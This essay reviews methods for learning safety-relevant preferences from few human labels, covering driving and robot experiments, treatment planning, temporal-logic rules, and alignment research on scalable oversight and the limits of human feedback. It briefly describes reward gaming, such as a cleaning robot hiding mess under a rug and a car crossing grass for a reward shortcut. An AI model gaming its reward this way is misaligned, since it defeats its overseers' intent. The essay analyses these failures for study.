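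*Dialectics of Alignment* (Hashemzadeh, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily such a loop can arise. The researchers trained a language model to answer sensitive questions safely without refusing outright, partly using 800 example responses written by GPT-4. Another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, then rated 91% of the trained model's responses as safe, up from 17% for the original model. The improvement is too large to be only an artefact. But if GPT-4 and GPT-4o both miss a certain kind of harm, the examples may contain it and the test won't reveal it. Hashemzadeh and colleagues also asked people to judge responses, a check that can break the loop, and report that these judgements support the automated scores.

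Using a different company's model as the judge should help, and Wang and colleagues kept the models that produced their recordings separate from those that judged them. This probably solves only part of the problem, because language models learn from much of the same text and may pick up the same misconceptions.

The designer should also save some of the doctor's labels for after training, because by then an omission that was once rare may have become common, like the rare output in the earlier example. The doctor still has to recognise the omission, so the auditor should be someone who knows what a safe answer contains.

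## Can each answer be made to carry more information?

A plain comparison yields at most one bit, however long the person thinks about it, but people usually know much more by the time they answer. Someone who has just watched two clips of a car knows whether the car left the road in either clip, roughly how bad it was, and why they prefer one clip to the other. A designer can ask for some of this information, but each extra question takes time or effort, and some of the answers are easy to misinterpret.

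### Asking for the reason

Kazantzidis and colleagues ask whether a choice was about safety. In their method, DROPJ, the user compares clips from drives in the learned simulator described earlier. For each pair, the user first says whether each clip is safe, which in the basic task means that the car stays off the grass. The program asks for a preference only if both clips are safe. It then turns the answers into a training label, the probability that the reward model should give to the first clip:

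| First clip | Second clip | Preferred clip | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | – | 1 |
| Unsafe | Safe | – | 0 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | – | 0.5 |
| Safe | Safe | First | 0.75 |
| Safe | Safe | Second | 0.25 |
| Safe | Safe | Neither | 0.5 |

With a label of 0.75, as with the probabilities from AI labelers, training stops widening the reward gap at a set point, here 1.1. A label of 1 sets no limit, so training keeps raising the safe clip's reward relative to the unsafe clip's. Ordinary preference learning already uses a label of 1 for every clear choice, so DROPJ increases the relative weight of safety by reducing the weight of everything else.

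The six possible outcomes could carry up to 2.6 bits, but the labels don't preserve all of it. Two unsafe clips get the same 0.5 as two equally good safe ones, so the reward model doesn't learn that both clips were unacceptable. It also doesn't learn which was worse, because a car that brushes the kerb counts the same as one that drives deep into the grass.

### What the driving tests found

The tests used Car Racing, a simple video game that stood in for the real world. The researchers recorded 600 drives to train the simulator, and a user then drove in it for ten episodes of about 30 seconds. An earlier method, ReQueST, computes informative clips instead of letting the user create them. It took more than three minutes per clip, so the user would have waited about four hours for the 75 clips used to train its best model. The user's five minutes of driving produced a more varied set of clips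 than ReQueST did.

Asking about safety added little time. A plain comparison took 7.1 seconds on average, and one with the safety questions took 7.9. At those rates, 500 pairs would take 59 minutes without the safety questions and 66 minutes with them.

Kazantzidis and colleagues measured safety as the share of each test drive spent on the grass or kerb. Plain preferences made no obvious difference to this share compared with simpler feedback in which the user rated single moments as good, neutral or unsafe. The model trained with safety reasons spent significantly less time on the grass than the models trained on plain preferences, whether those allowed ties (p = 0.02) or not (p = 0.004). It slowed down for bends, where the other cars often ran wide or spun. It also scored lower for covering the track than the model trained on preferences with ties (p = 0.006).

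These p-values come from ten test drives with the best model for each method, so they show that the models differ, but not that the method would work for most users. One person gave the answers for the main comparison. A second person then labeled all the DROPJ pairs, and the car trained on those labels never touched the grass and scored about as well as the car trained on the first person's labels.

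The two people agreed much more about safety than about taste. Among the pairs both answered, they disagreed on 2% of those with an unsafe clip and 23% of those with two safe clips. This supports treating the two kinds of answer differently, although leaving the road is a danger that is unusually easy to see.

DROPJ also tolerated mistakes about which of two safe clips a person preferred. When the researchers randomly changed 60% of these answers, the car's score fell only slightly and the car still stayed on the road, while the cars trained on plain preferences got much worse. DROPJ was less tolerant of mistakes about safety, which it partly withstood up to an error rate of 10%, but it failed above 15%.

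The method is less well suited to sparse labels than its easy extra question suggests, because its safety advantage appeared only after about 300 answers, or 39 minutes of labeling. Giving 60 answers would take eight minutes, but the experiments give no reason to expect a safer car from so few.

The results were also less clear in a harder version of the game with potholes and other cars. The user named the most serious problem in each pair, and each problem had its own label. With potholes alone, giving safety reasons a label of 1 and other reasons 0.75 again made the car safer. When other cars were added, the same labels reduced collisions with cars but increased contact with potholes and grass, compared with using 1 for every reason. This version needed 1,500 answers at about nine seconds each, or nearly four hours of labeling.

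Small changes to the labels had large effects. Lowering the label for collisions from 1 to 0.98 made collisions more common, some of which pushed the car into potholes. With a label of 0.98, training stops widening the reward gap at 3.9, whereas a label of 1 sets no limit. A designer who picks these numbers decides how much each danger matters, and the user's answers don't establish whether the numbers are right.

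### Does the proof support the claim?

Kazantzidis and colleagues also present a theorem, which states that reward models trained with safety reasons prioritise safe behaviour over other goals. Their proof looks at how strongly each pair pushes on the reward model during training. The strength of the push is the distance between the model's prediction and the label:

push = |prediction − label|

An untrained model predicts 0.5 for every pair. At that point, a pair with a safety reason pushes the model with a strength of 0.5, compared with 0.25 for a pair with any other reason. The conclusion of the proof is that training puts more pressure on the model to get safety right.

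This is true at the start of training, but it doesn't prove the theorem. Once the model predicts 0.95 for a safety pair, the push falls to 0.05, below the 0.25 from an ordinary pair that the model hasn't learned yet. Ordinary pairs can also outweigh safety pairs by number. At the start, 20 safety pairs push with a total strength of 10, and 100 ordinary pairs with 25. In the experiment, about three-quarters of the pairs that at least one of the two people answered contained an unsafe clip, because the user had deliberately driven onto the grass. A dataset with few dangerous clips would be much less favourable.

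Even a model that fits the labels almost perfectly can lead the car onto the grass. Suppose it gives a reward of 1.1 for each new stretch of road and −5 for each step on the grass. If the ordinary pairs differ by one stretch of road, it predicts 0.75 for them, matching the labels. If the safety pairs differ by one step on the grass, it predicts 0.993. The car then finds a shortcut that crosses the grass for one step and gains five stretches of road. The shortcut is worth 5.5 − 5 = 0.5 more than staying on the road, so the car takes it. The labels rule this out only if the user has compared such shortcuts.

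The experiments are therefore better evidence for DROPJ than the theorem is. They show that this weighting made a car safer in one game with a visible hazard, when the user gave hundreds of answers and many unsafe examples.

### Labeling safety separately

A designer can also keep the safety judgements as separate labels. *Safety-Aware Preference-Based Learning for Safety-Critical Control* (Cosner, Tucker and colleagues, 2021) does this to tune the controller of a four-legged robot. The robot tries several settings, and the user says which performed better and labels each one "safe" or "unsafe". The algorithm, Safety-Aware LineCoSpar, treats a setting as safe if its reward is above a fixed threshold β, which provides an absolute standard that comparisons lack.

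Before each round, the algorithm keeps only the settings that satisfy

estimated reward + λ × standard deviation > β

and chooses the next ones to try from among them. The designer sets λ. Suppose β is 0 and a setting has an estimated reward of −0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.6. If λ is 1, the sum is 0.1 and the robot may try the setting, although it is probably unsafe. If λ is −1, the robot also avoids a setting with an estimate of 0.4, because 0.4 − 0.6 is below zero. A negative λ gives the same kind of caution as pessimistic learning. In simulations, lower values of λ led the algorithm to try fewer unsafe settings and only slightly slowed its search for the best one.

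The algorithm avoids "unsafe" settings, meaning undesirable rather than catastrophic ones, but does not guarantee that it will never try one. Cosner and colleagues accept this because a separate part of the controller, built on a mathematical model of the robot, restricts the robot's movements to keep it safe. Without that restriction, the algorithm would be a poor choice for a robot working next to a wheelchair.

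Another difficulty is that a single reward has to account for both the comparisons, which are meant to describe performance, and the labels, which are meant to describe safety. A user may prefer a fast setting to a slower one but label the fast one unsafe and the slower one safe. The comparison then implies that the fast setting should have the higher reward, but the labels imply the opposite, so the algorithm can only find a compromise. DROPJ avoids this contradiction by never asking for a preference between a safe clip and an unsafe one, but it then can't learn how much performance the user gives up for safety.

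### Stating limits as numbers

Experts often know some of their limits. In brachytherapy, doctors treat cancer by placing a radioactive source inside the body, near the tumour. A doctor planning this treatment for cervical cancer might want at least 95% of the tumour to receive the intended dose and refuse any plan below 90%. The doctor might also want the bladder dose to be below 513 centigrays and never accept 601. Learning these four numbers from comparisons would waste most of the doctor's answers.

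*Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (Chen, Truong and colleagues, 2025) lets the user set soft bounds, which are targets, and hard bounds, which are limits. The program shows a few plans that fit the current bounds, the user moves one bound, and the program searches again. If the user moves the bound with a slider that has 16 distinguishable positions, each adjustment carries up to four bits of information.

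The program also infers from the adjustment a ranking of all the plans that the user never gave. It assumes that the plans closest to the new bound interest the user most, and uses this ranking to update its estimate of how the user weighs the goals. But a doctor who lowers the bladder limit from 601 to 550 may simply want less radiation, in which case a plan at 450 is better than one at 549.

In one study, 21 Mechanical Turk workers looked for a magazine cover with the right balance of realism and vivid colour. They rated the method as more mentally demanding than pairwise comparisons (3.75 against 2.75 out of 5), but better for expressing what they wanted (4.25 against 3.20). By the second round, they had seen better options with the method than with comparisons, although the difference was only just significant.

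Chen and colleagues then asked one medical expert to plan treatments for three past patients, with 30 minutes per plan. They scored each plan relative to the one doctors had approved at the time, which was set at 1. Adjusting bounds gave an average score of 1.11, and pairwise comparisons gave 0.80. For one patient, the expert adjusted bounds and found a plan with 96.0% tumour coverage and a bladder dose of 436 centigrays, better on both measures than the approved plan. The best plan the expert found for that patient with pairwise comparisons had 89.0% coverage and a dose of 556 centigrays.

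The gap is large, but a test with one expert and three patients can't show how other doctors would do. The score also averages six goals, so a good result on one could hide a broken limit on another. The program treats every bound as a noisy reading of what the user wants. That is reasonable for a target, but if a hospital has fixed a maximum dose, the program should apply that number exactly.

### Saying it in words

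A sentence can convey a preference, the situation it applies to and the reason for it in a few seconds. Shankar and colleagues use such sentences so that people with paralysis don't have to answer long series of comparisons. A user watches a robot prepare a meal and comments freely, for example that it came too close on the left and felt unsafe. A language model uses a framework from occupational therapy to relate the comment to the user's physical and psychological needs. It then writes rules such as "keep a medium distance, but a large one when approaching from the side", and turns them into a decision tree for the robot to follow.

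Because a language model's output varies from run to run, the system produces ten sets of trees, and a second language model picks the best. The second model checks only the structure of the trees, such as whether every branch ends in a valid setting, so a tree that sends the robot too close to the user could still get a perfect score.

Ten adults with paralysis tried three ways of giving their preferences on a robot's speed, its distance and how often it should notify them. They watched videos of the robot rather than seeing it in person.

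| Method | Average time | Amount completed |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | 4 min 10 s | All |
| Free comments | 6 min 16 s | All |
| Pairwise comparisons | 30 min (limit) | 41 of 153 |

Participants rated the comments as less burdensome than the comparisons on every scale, including mental demand, physical demand and frustration. Shankar and colleagues report no significance test for the differences in ratings, but the difference in time is hard to dispute.

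The study shows less about comparisons than it seems to. The researchers asked about all 153 possible pairs instead of choosing the informative ones, and a good program would need far fewer. They write that fatigue ended the sessions early, but they had set the 30-minute limit in advance. Participants also differed by only about two in the number of pairs they completed. Their impairments were so different that exhaustion would probably have produced a wider spread, so the length of the videos may have affected the pace more. At about 44 seconds per pair, 20 well-chosen comparisons would have taken 15 minutes, and the study doesn't show how tiring that would have been.

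It is also unclear whether the comments led to better behaviour. Participants approved of the rules derived from their own comments, but they had no alternative for comparison and might have approved of a sensible default too. Three occupational therapists judged the rules safe and faithful to what users had said. Nobody compared the rules with ones learned from pairwise answers, because the pairwise sessions were incomplete.

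The questionnaire was the quickest method. Shankar and colleagues rightly object that someone has to write a new one for every robot and situation, but asking directly may be enough for three settings with a few levels each. Free comments are most useful when the designer doesn't know what to ask. However, people comment only on what they have seen, so a user who has never seen the robot drop a knife is unlikely to mention knives.

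### Leaving safety out of the questions

If the designer can write down what is unsafe, the system doesn't have to learn it from people's answers. Karagulle and colleagues write traffic rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time. The language combines measurements such as speed and position with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". One rule requires the car to eventually come to a complete stop at the stop sign, and another requires it to wait until a pedestrian has left the crossing.

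For any drive, the logic yields a number called robustness. It is positive if the drive follows the rule and negative if it breaks it, and its size is the margin. When a rule has two parts that must both hold, the smaller margin counts. Karagulle and colleagues multiply each margin by a positive weight, which they learn from the user's comparisons:

score = min(w₁ × margin₁, w₂ × margin₂)

Suppose the first margin measures distance from a pedestrian and the second measures how far the car stays below the speed limit. Drive A has margins of 3 and 1, and drive B has 1.5 and 2. With both weights at 1, A scores 1 and B scores 1.5. If the user prefers A, the program can lower w₁ to 0.5, which leaves A at 1 and reduces B to 0.75. Drive C stays far from the pedestrian but exceeds the speed limit, with margins of 10 and −1. Its score is negative for any positive weights, because multiplying a margin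 by a positive number can't change its sign, so no set of answers can rank a drive that breaks the rules above one that follows them.

If a user likes to roll slowly through stop signs, the program can't fit those answers, so it looks for the weights that agree with as many of the user's other answers as possible. It tries 1,000 random sets of weights and keeps the best. A more sophisticated search gave similar results on the stop-sign task but was much slower.

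In a pilot study, eight people per scenario each compared 50 pairs of simulated drives, all of which followed the rules. The program learned from 35 pairs and predicted the choices for the other 15. It got 77% right in the stop sign scenario and 91% in the pedestrian crossing scenario, compared with 76% and 88% for a Bradley-Terry model. Restricting the program to the rules therefore didn't make it worse at predicting preferences, though the differences are too small to show that it was better.

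The safety test used one participant's answers. After training on the 50 rule-abiding pairs, each method had to choose between a drive that obeyed the stop rule and one that broke it. The Bradley-Terry model chose the drive that obeyed the rule only 40% of the time, which is worse than guessing. With 50 extra training pairs that included violations, it reached 87%. The temporal-logic method scored 100% both times, which its design guarantees.

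This is a good demonstration of how badly preferences about safe options can extend to unsafe ones, but it isn't a fair comparison, because a designer who has the rule could also use it to discard the unlawful drives and let a Bradley-Terry model rank the rest. That would score 100% too, since the safety comes from the rule. The weighted formula's advantages are that a program can use it directly to plan the car's movements and a person can read the weights.

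The guarantee also depends on accurate measurements. If the car's camera misses a pedestrian, the formula scores the drive as if the crossing were empty, so a dangerous drive can get a positive score.

Karagulle and colleagues say that even 50 pairs could be overwhelming, and name active learning as their next step. They report no measurements of effort or fatigue. The concern about overwhelming people still supports their approach, because every question they ask is about taste, so a wrong answer leads to an annoying ride rather than a crash.

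### Finding the best weights

Random search may miss the weights that fit the answers best. Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (2025), in *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*, replace it with an exact method. The difficulty is that weights inside a nested formula multiply each other, which makes the problem very hard for standard solvers. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums:

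log(w × margin) = log w + log margin

Negative margins have no logarithm, so the program first removes the parts of the formula that can't affect the result. If a robot must visit room A or room B and visits only A, the margin for B is negative. An "or" rule uses the larger margin, so B can't affect the result whatever its weight. After this pruning, all the remaining margins have the same sign. A solver can then find the weights that agree with the most answers, given enough time. The method also accepts demonstrations of good behaviour and rankings, which it breaks into pairs.

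They tested it on a simulated robot with only five comparisons. Reversing one of the five answers changed the robot's route, which they present as a sign that the method responds to small changes in preference. But with so few labels, a single careless click would have the same effect, although the route would still avoid the forbidden area.

A larger test used Formula 1 results in place of human preferences. The program learned from three past races at Monza and predicted the order of the finishers in the 2025 race. The solver ordered 93% of pairs correctly in the training races, compared with 87% for random search. In the new race it ordered only 82% correctly, and random search did about as well. When the test included cars that failed to finish, the solver scored 85% on the new race with the full formula. With a formula that ignored lap times, it scored 65%, although it had fitted the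 training races better. Finding the best weights therefore doesn't help much if the formula leaves out something important, such as lap times.

### Who writes the rules?

Karagulle and colleagues concede in the 2025 paper that their method needs experts who can write such formulas. These are easy to write for a stop sign but not for allocating kidneys. Experts could write a rule to exclude patients who would not survive the operation, but that rule couldn't be used to choose between those who would benefit.

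The rules can also be learned. Researchers have written programs that infer temporal-logic formulas from examples. The method of Li and colleagues, described earlier, doesn't need a formula because it learns a constraint from comparisons and safety labels. The robot then maximises its reward among the runs whose estimated cost is within the limit. This is stricter than adding a penalty to the reward. In the shortcut example, the car crossed the grass because five stretches of road outweighed the penalty. A constraint that forbids grass would rule out that route however much distance it saved.

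The number of answers this takes depends on how much of the rule is unknown. Suppose the designer knows that the robot must keep a minimum distance from a wheelchair, but not what that distance should be. With 20 possible distances, five error-free safety labels are enough to find it. If the minimum also rises with speed, and there are 20 speeds, there are about 138 billion possible rules. Finding the right one takes at least 38 error-free labels, and a program that follows the boundary step by step never needs more than 39. One person can give that many labels, but this leaves little room to allow for mistakes or add a third factor, such as whether the robot is carrying something hot.

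A learned rule also gives a weaker guarantee than a written one. A written rule about stop signs applies at junctions no labeler has seen, because its writer meant it to. But a rule inferred from 50 labels may fit all of them and still be wrong about a situation they didn't include. If the learned rule is a formula, an expert can read it and notice that something is missing, which is much harder with a neural network.

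Karagulle and colleagues suggest that language models could translate plain descriptions into formulas. A wheelchair user might say that the robot should never come up on the left, and the program could then show a few movements that the formula allows and a few that it forbids. The user could check the formula with only a handful of answers, provided that one of the examples shows whether the program took "left" to mean the user's left or the robot's.

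## What do alignment researchers conclude from the shortage of human labels?

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. It took up preference learning because many intentions are hard to write down, so a shortage of labels threatens the whole approach. The worry can be put as a short argument:

1. Preference learning can align a system only if people supply enough sound judgements to pick out the objective they have in mind.
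2. In high-stakes decisions, sound judgements are few.
3. Therefore the objective that the system learns depends largely on the designer's assumptions.

Sound judgements are scarce partly because labels are costly. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) adds that complex behaviour is hard for people to evaluate, especially when the stakes are high.

How much the designer's assumptions matter depends on how many unknowns have to be estimated from the labels. Suppose a hospital's transplant committee has chosen 50 times which of two patients should receive a kidney. If the designer describes patients by five features, as in the earlier example, there is about a 75% chance that these choices give the right direction for all five weights. The committee's judgements then shape much of the rule. But the designer chose the features, and a feature left off the list has no influence, however much the committee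 cares about it.

If the designer instead uses the 4,096 features of a language model, 50 answers can provide information about at most 50 independent combinations of them. The programmer's method of pulling estimates towards zero determines the other 4,046, so the argument's conclusion is clearly true in this case.

Some researchers reject the second premise because they expect to get much more from the same amount of human judgement. Others think the designer's assumptions would matter even if labels were plentiful. A third group rejects the first premise and bases the objective on written standards instead of judgements of individual cases.

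### Making human judgement go further

Christiano and colleagues tried to reduce the human time needed for training. They used a reward model so that people had to judge less than 1% of a system's behaviour, instead of watching hundreds or thousands of hours of it. They estimated that this reduced the human time needed roughly a thousandfold. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 human judgements, which took less than an hour to give.

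"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" estimates that 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing for one Atari game cost about $25. It concludes that further reductions in the number of labels would soon bring little benefit. That conclusion is reasonable for contractors who read a task description of one or two sentences and then answer in three to five seconds. But at three minutes per pair, 5,000 labels would take each member of a transplant committee 250 hours.

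Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising a system with limited human time. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) illustrates it with an office-cleaning robot. Ideally, the robot's reward would be how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours. Nobody can do that after every training run, so the robot has to learn from signals that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible. But a robot that learns only from visible dirt may hide the mess under the rug.

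Alignment researchers propose using a few thorough inspections to learn which easily collected signals are reliable, and when. If a cleaning robot's final reward comes from thorough inspections, it no longer benefits from hiding the mess. A hospital could do something similar by checking whether predicted survival after a transplant matches the committee's choices. If it matches 45 of 50 choices, the 95% confidence interval for the true agreement rate runs from about 78% to 97%. The disagreements might also all involve the same kind of patient, such as older people with young children.

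In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) set out a research programme based on the assumptions that a system can learn a user's intentions accurately enough and that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. They leave open whether a system can learn those intentions accurately enough from a practical amount of feedback.

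Alignment researchers suggest that capable systems might need fewer human labels, because a system that already has a concept of fairness needs fewer examples to learn what a user considers fair. But they also say that even many labels may not be enough without the right inductive bias, the built-in tendencies that determine how a model generalizes. In saying this, they concede part of the argument's conclusion, because designers influence those tendencies when they choose a model and training method.

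Leike and colleagues propose recursive reward modeling for outcomes that people can't evaluate unaided. A person first trains an assistant on a simpler task, then uses its help to evaluate a more capable system, and so on. To train a system that writes novels, for example, the person could use assistants that summarise the plot and check the grammar. The researchers don't know whether the assistants' mistakes would grow or shrink from one step to the next, and they stress that success isn't guaranteed.

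There is some evidence that assistants help. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Askell and colleagues (2022) let people consult an unreliable chatbot on difficult questions. Participants did substantially better than the chatbot alone, and better than they did without it. But the researchers could score the answers, and nobody can score a choice between two kidney patients in the same way.

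Scalable oversight also remains unproven in everyday use. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports progress in limited scenarios, but no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production. Companies might use them without saying so.

Under this approach, the hospital would treat its 50 answers as a starting point. AI assistants would summarise patients' files so that the committee could judge more cases, and the system would refer low-confidence cases to the committee. If the hospital allocates 200 kidneys a year and the system refers a fifth of the decisions, the committee adds 40 labels in the first year, nearly doubling the data.

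Christiano and colleagues' experiments support collecting labels throughout training. When the researchers collected all the labels at the start, a system playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so its rallies were very long.

But the committee would never see the cases where the system was confident and wrong unless the hospital also sent it a random sample of confident decisions. Leike and colleagues wrote in 2018 that reliably recognising unfamiliar situations would require better uncertainty estimates than deep learning could provide.

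The assistants could introduce errors of their own. If summaries omit an important fact for 5% of patients, about 10% of pairs are affected, because each pair involves two summaries.

Evaluation is also not always easier than production. Leike and colleagues acknowledge this exception for tasks with very few possible outcomes, such as yes or no. Choosing between two patients is such a task, because the committee has to make the whole decision itself to judge whether the system was right to pick patient A.

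Alignment researchers propose asking the system for an explanation as well, since checking an explanation is usually easier than writing one. An explanation would help the committee spot a misread blood test, but it would help less with the moral trade-off, because a good writer could argue convincingly for choosing either patient.

### Limits that more labels don't remove

In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) sort the weaknesses of this training method into "tractable" and "fundamental" ones. They consider careless mistakes and unrepresentative labelers tractable because better methods could largely deal with them. The fundamental ones include people's inability to evaluate difficult work. They cite an experiment in which people checking summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even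 with unlimited time.

One of their examples shows why more comparisons may not help. An evaluator always values action A at 1. The evaluator values action B at 10 in 40% of cases, but overlooks its merits in the other 60% and values it at 0. The evaluator's values for B average 4, yet A wins 60% of the comparisons. A Bradley-Terry model therefore scores A about 0.4 higher than B, and more comparisons would only make that figure more precise. A transplant committee could make the same mistake about patients whose strongest claim is easy to miss in a long file.

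Casper and colleagues also say that many different reward functions can fit the same labels, even with infinite data. This is compatible with Leike and colleagues' claim that infinite data from the right distribution would be enough to learn the correct reward function. Leike and colleagues have in mind an extreme case in which a model could store the right reward for every situation, which requires accurate feedback about every situation the system will meet. Real labels leave out some situations and contain mistakes, and 50 answers about kidney patients fall far short of what that case requires.

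Casper and colleagues also use "fundamental" in a weaker sense than the word suggests, for any problem whose full solution would require something other than reinforcement learning from human feedback. A hospital that adds a written rule or a human review has already gone beyond that method. They call the distinction between tractable and fundamental problems soft, and some of their classifications are debatable. For example, they classify mistakes caused by lack of time as tractable and the trade-off between cost and quality as fundamental, but one way to prevent those mistakes is to pay experts to take longer.

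They recommend combining several safety measures that fail in different ways. A second check adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first, as with the AI judges described earlier. This can happen when both checks rely on the same faulty summary of a patient's file. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that measures with unrelated failures may be hard to find.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object to the reward function itself, because it implies that for any two options, either one is better or they are equally good. People sometimes hold neither view. Suppose the committee can't choose between a patient who has waited seven years and one who would gain more years of life. If it considered the two claims exactly equal, one extra month of expected life for the second patient should settle the matter. If it still can't choose with the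 extra month, it doesn't consider the claims equal, and no pair of numbers can represent its view.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention one alternative, giving each option a range of values. If the first patient's range runs from 0.4 to 0.8 and the second's from 0.5 to 0.7, the system doesn't rank either above the other. It ranks a third patient, with a range from 0.1 to 0.3, below both.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept ordinary reward learning for narrow tasks in which people readily trade one value against another, such as buying groceries or planning a trip. Kidney allocation is also narrow, but it involves the kind of sharp moral dilemma that they exclude, so on their view 50,000 answers wouldn't make a single reward function suitable for it.

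That objection goes too far for the easy cases. In the kidney studies, people almost never changed their minds when one patient had a much stronger claim, so a learned score could reasonably rank the patients in such pairs. The objection is much stronger for the contested pairs, which are also the ones a hospital most wants help with.

A hospital that took these limits seriously would use the learned ranking to advise the committee, not to replace it. It would record every member's vote, because a 5–4 decision and a 9–0 decision look identical if the data contain only the winner. Casper and colleagues warn that standard training treats disagreement as noise, so the majority's preferences prevail. The system would give no recommendation when the committee had been badly split on similar cases.

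The main danger is that busy committee members may approve whatever the system recommends without properly checking it, particularly if it is usually right. If the system leaves most pairs of patients unranked, the committee has nearly as much work as before. Someone still has to decide which patient in an unranked pair gets a kidney, perhaps at night and with little time, and those hurried decisions could be less consistent than the system's ranking.

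### Replacing cases with standards

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a different use for labels, as evidence about a standard that the system should follow instead of anyone's preferences. People who compare chatbot answers for a company are usually judging how well each answer meets a standard, such as harmlessness, rather than saying what they want for themselves. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that the right standard depends on the system's role, and that everyone with a stake should help negotiate it. They count Constitutional AI, the use of written principles described earlier, as a step in this direction.

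A written standard can cover cases that nobody has labeled, so 50 answers no longer have to determine the whole objective. It still reflects the designer's assumptions, but other people can read and dispute them.

Very specific rules work only in simple settings. For example, a robot helicopter can be programmed to climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. This rule works because only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them all. Amodei and colleagues, who give this example, doubt that anyone could list every possible failure for a system that runs a power grid.

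General principles cover more situations, but someone has to interpret them. In 2024, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubted that language models could do this reliably, citing studies in which strong models had difficulty matching people's judgements on subtle moral questions. Newer models may do better, but without a theory of what counts as good moral reasoning, we can check their answers only against human judgements, which are fallible and, in this case, scarce.

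The people who negotiate the standard also need a way to settle disagreements. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss giving more weight to those whom a decision affects most, or giving some people a veto. Neither works easily for kidney allocation, because every patient on the waiting list has a great deal at stake and could veto any rule that put someone else first. A veto could apply only to rules that a patient could reasonably reject, such as one that favours the rich, but people would then have to agree on what is reasonable.

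### What developers disclose

AI companies already use written standards. In 2024, OpenAI published its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. Lambert argues that companies originally collected human feedback to align models with people's preferences, but that in practice the aim is now to make models effective.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much human preference data still contributes to safety training. Lambert points out that companies keep their training methods closed, so nobody else can check whether a finished model reflects the instructions that labelers received. OpenAI released its labeling instructions for InstructGPT in 2022 but later deleted them. Very few open models come with human preference data and an account of how the developers collected it. A published standard therefore shows what a company wants from a model, but not whether human labels, AI labels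 or something else produced the model's behaviour.

A hospital could be more open than that by having its committee write and publish a policy, then using the 50 answers to clarify whatever the policy leaves vague. Suppose the policy says that waiting time, urgency, expected benefit and dependents all count. These four factors form six pairs that can conflict, so the hospital has about eight answers for each conflict.

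If the committee never made mistakes, eight answers could narrow the exchange rate between two factors, such as years waited and years of life gained, to one of 256 intervals. If the committee answers each question three times to guard against mistakes, eight answers cover only two questions, which narrow the rate to one of four intervals. Either way, almost no answers are left for testing the finished policy.

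Members may also agree on the policy's wording but disagree about what it means. One may take "urgency" to mean the risk of dying this month, and another may take it to mean how badly a patient is suffering. Both can sign the policy, and the system will then apply the meaning set by its designer or language model. The hospital could detect such disagreements by asking members to judge a few cases separately before they discuss them.

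A policy can also omit a claim to priority that many people would recognise. Suppose a woman who once donated a kidney to a stranger now needs one herself and has only just joined the waiting list. A policy based on the four factors might rank her near the bottom. Fifty answers about ordinary patients wouldn't reveal the omission either. A committee member could spot it from her file, but only if the system referred her case or the hospital checked the system's decisions before acting on them.
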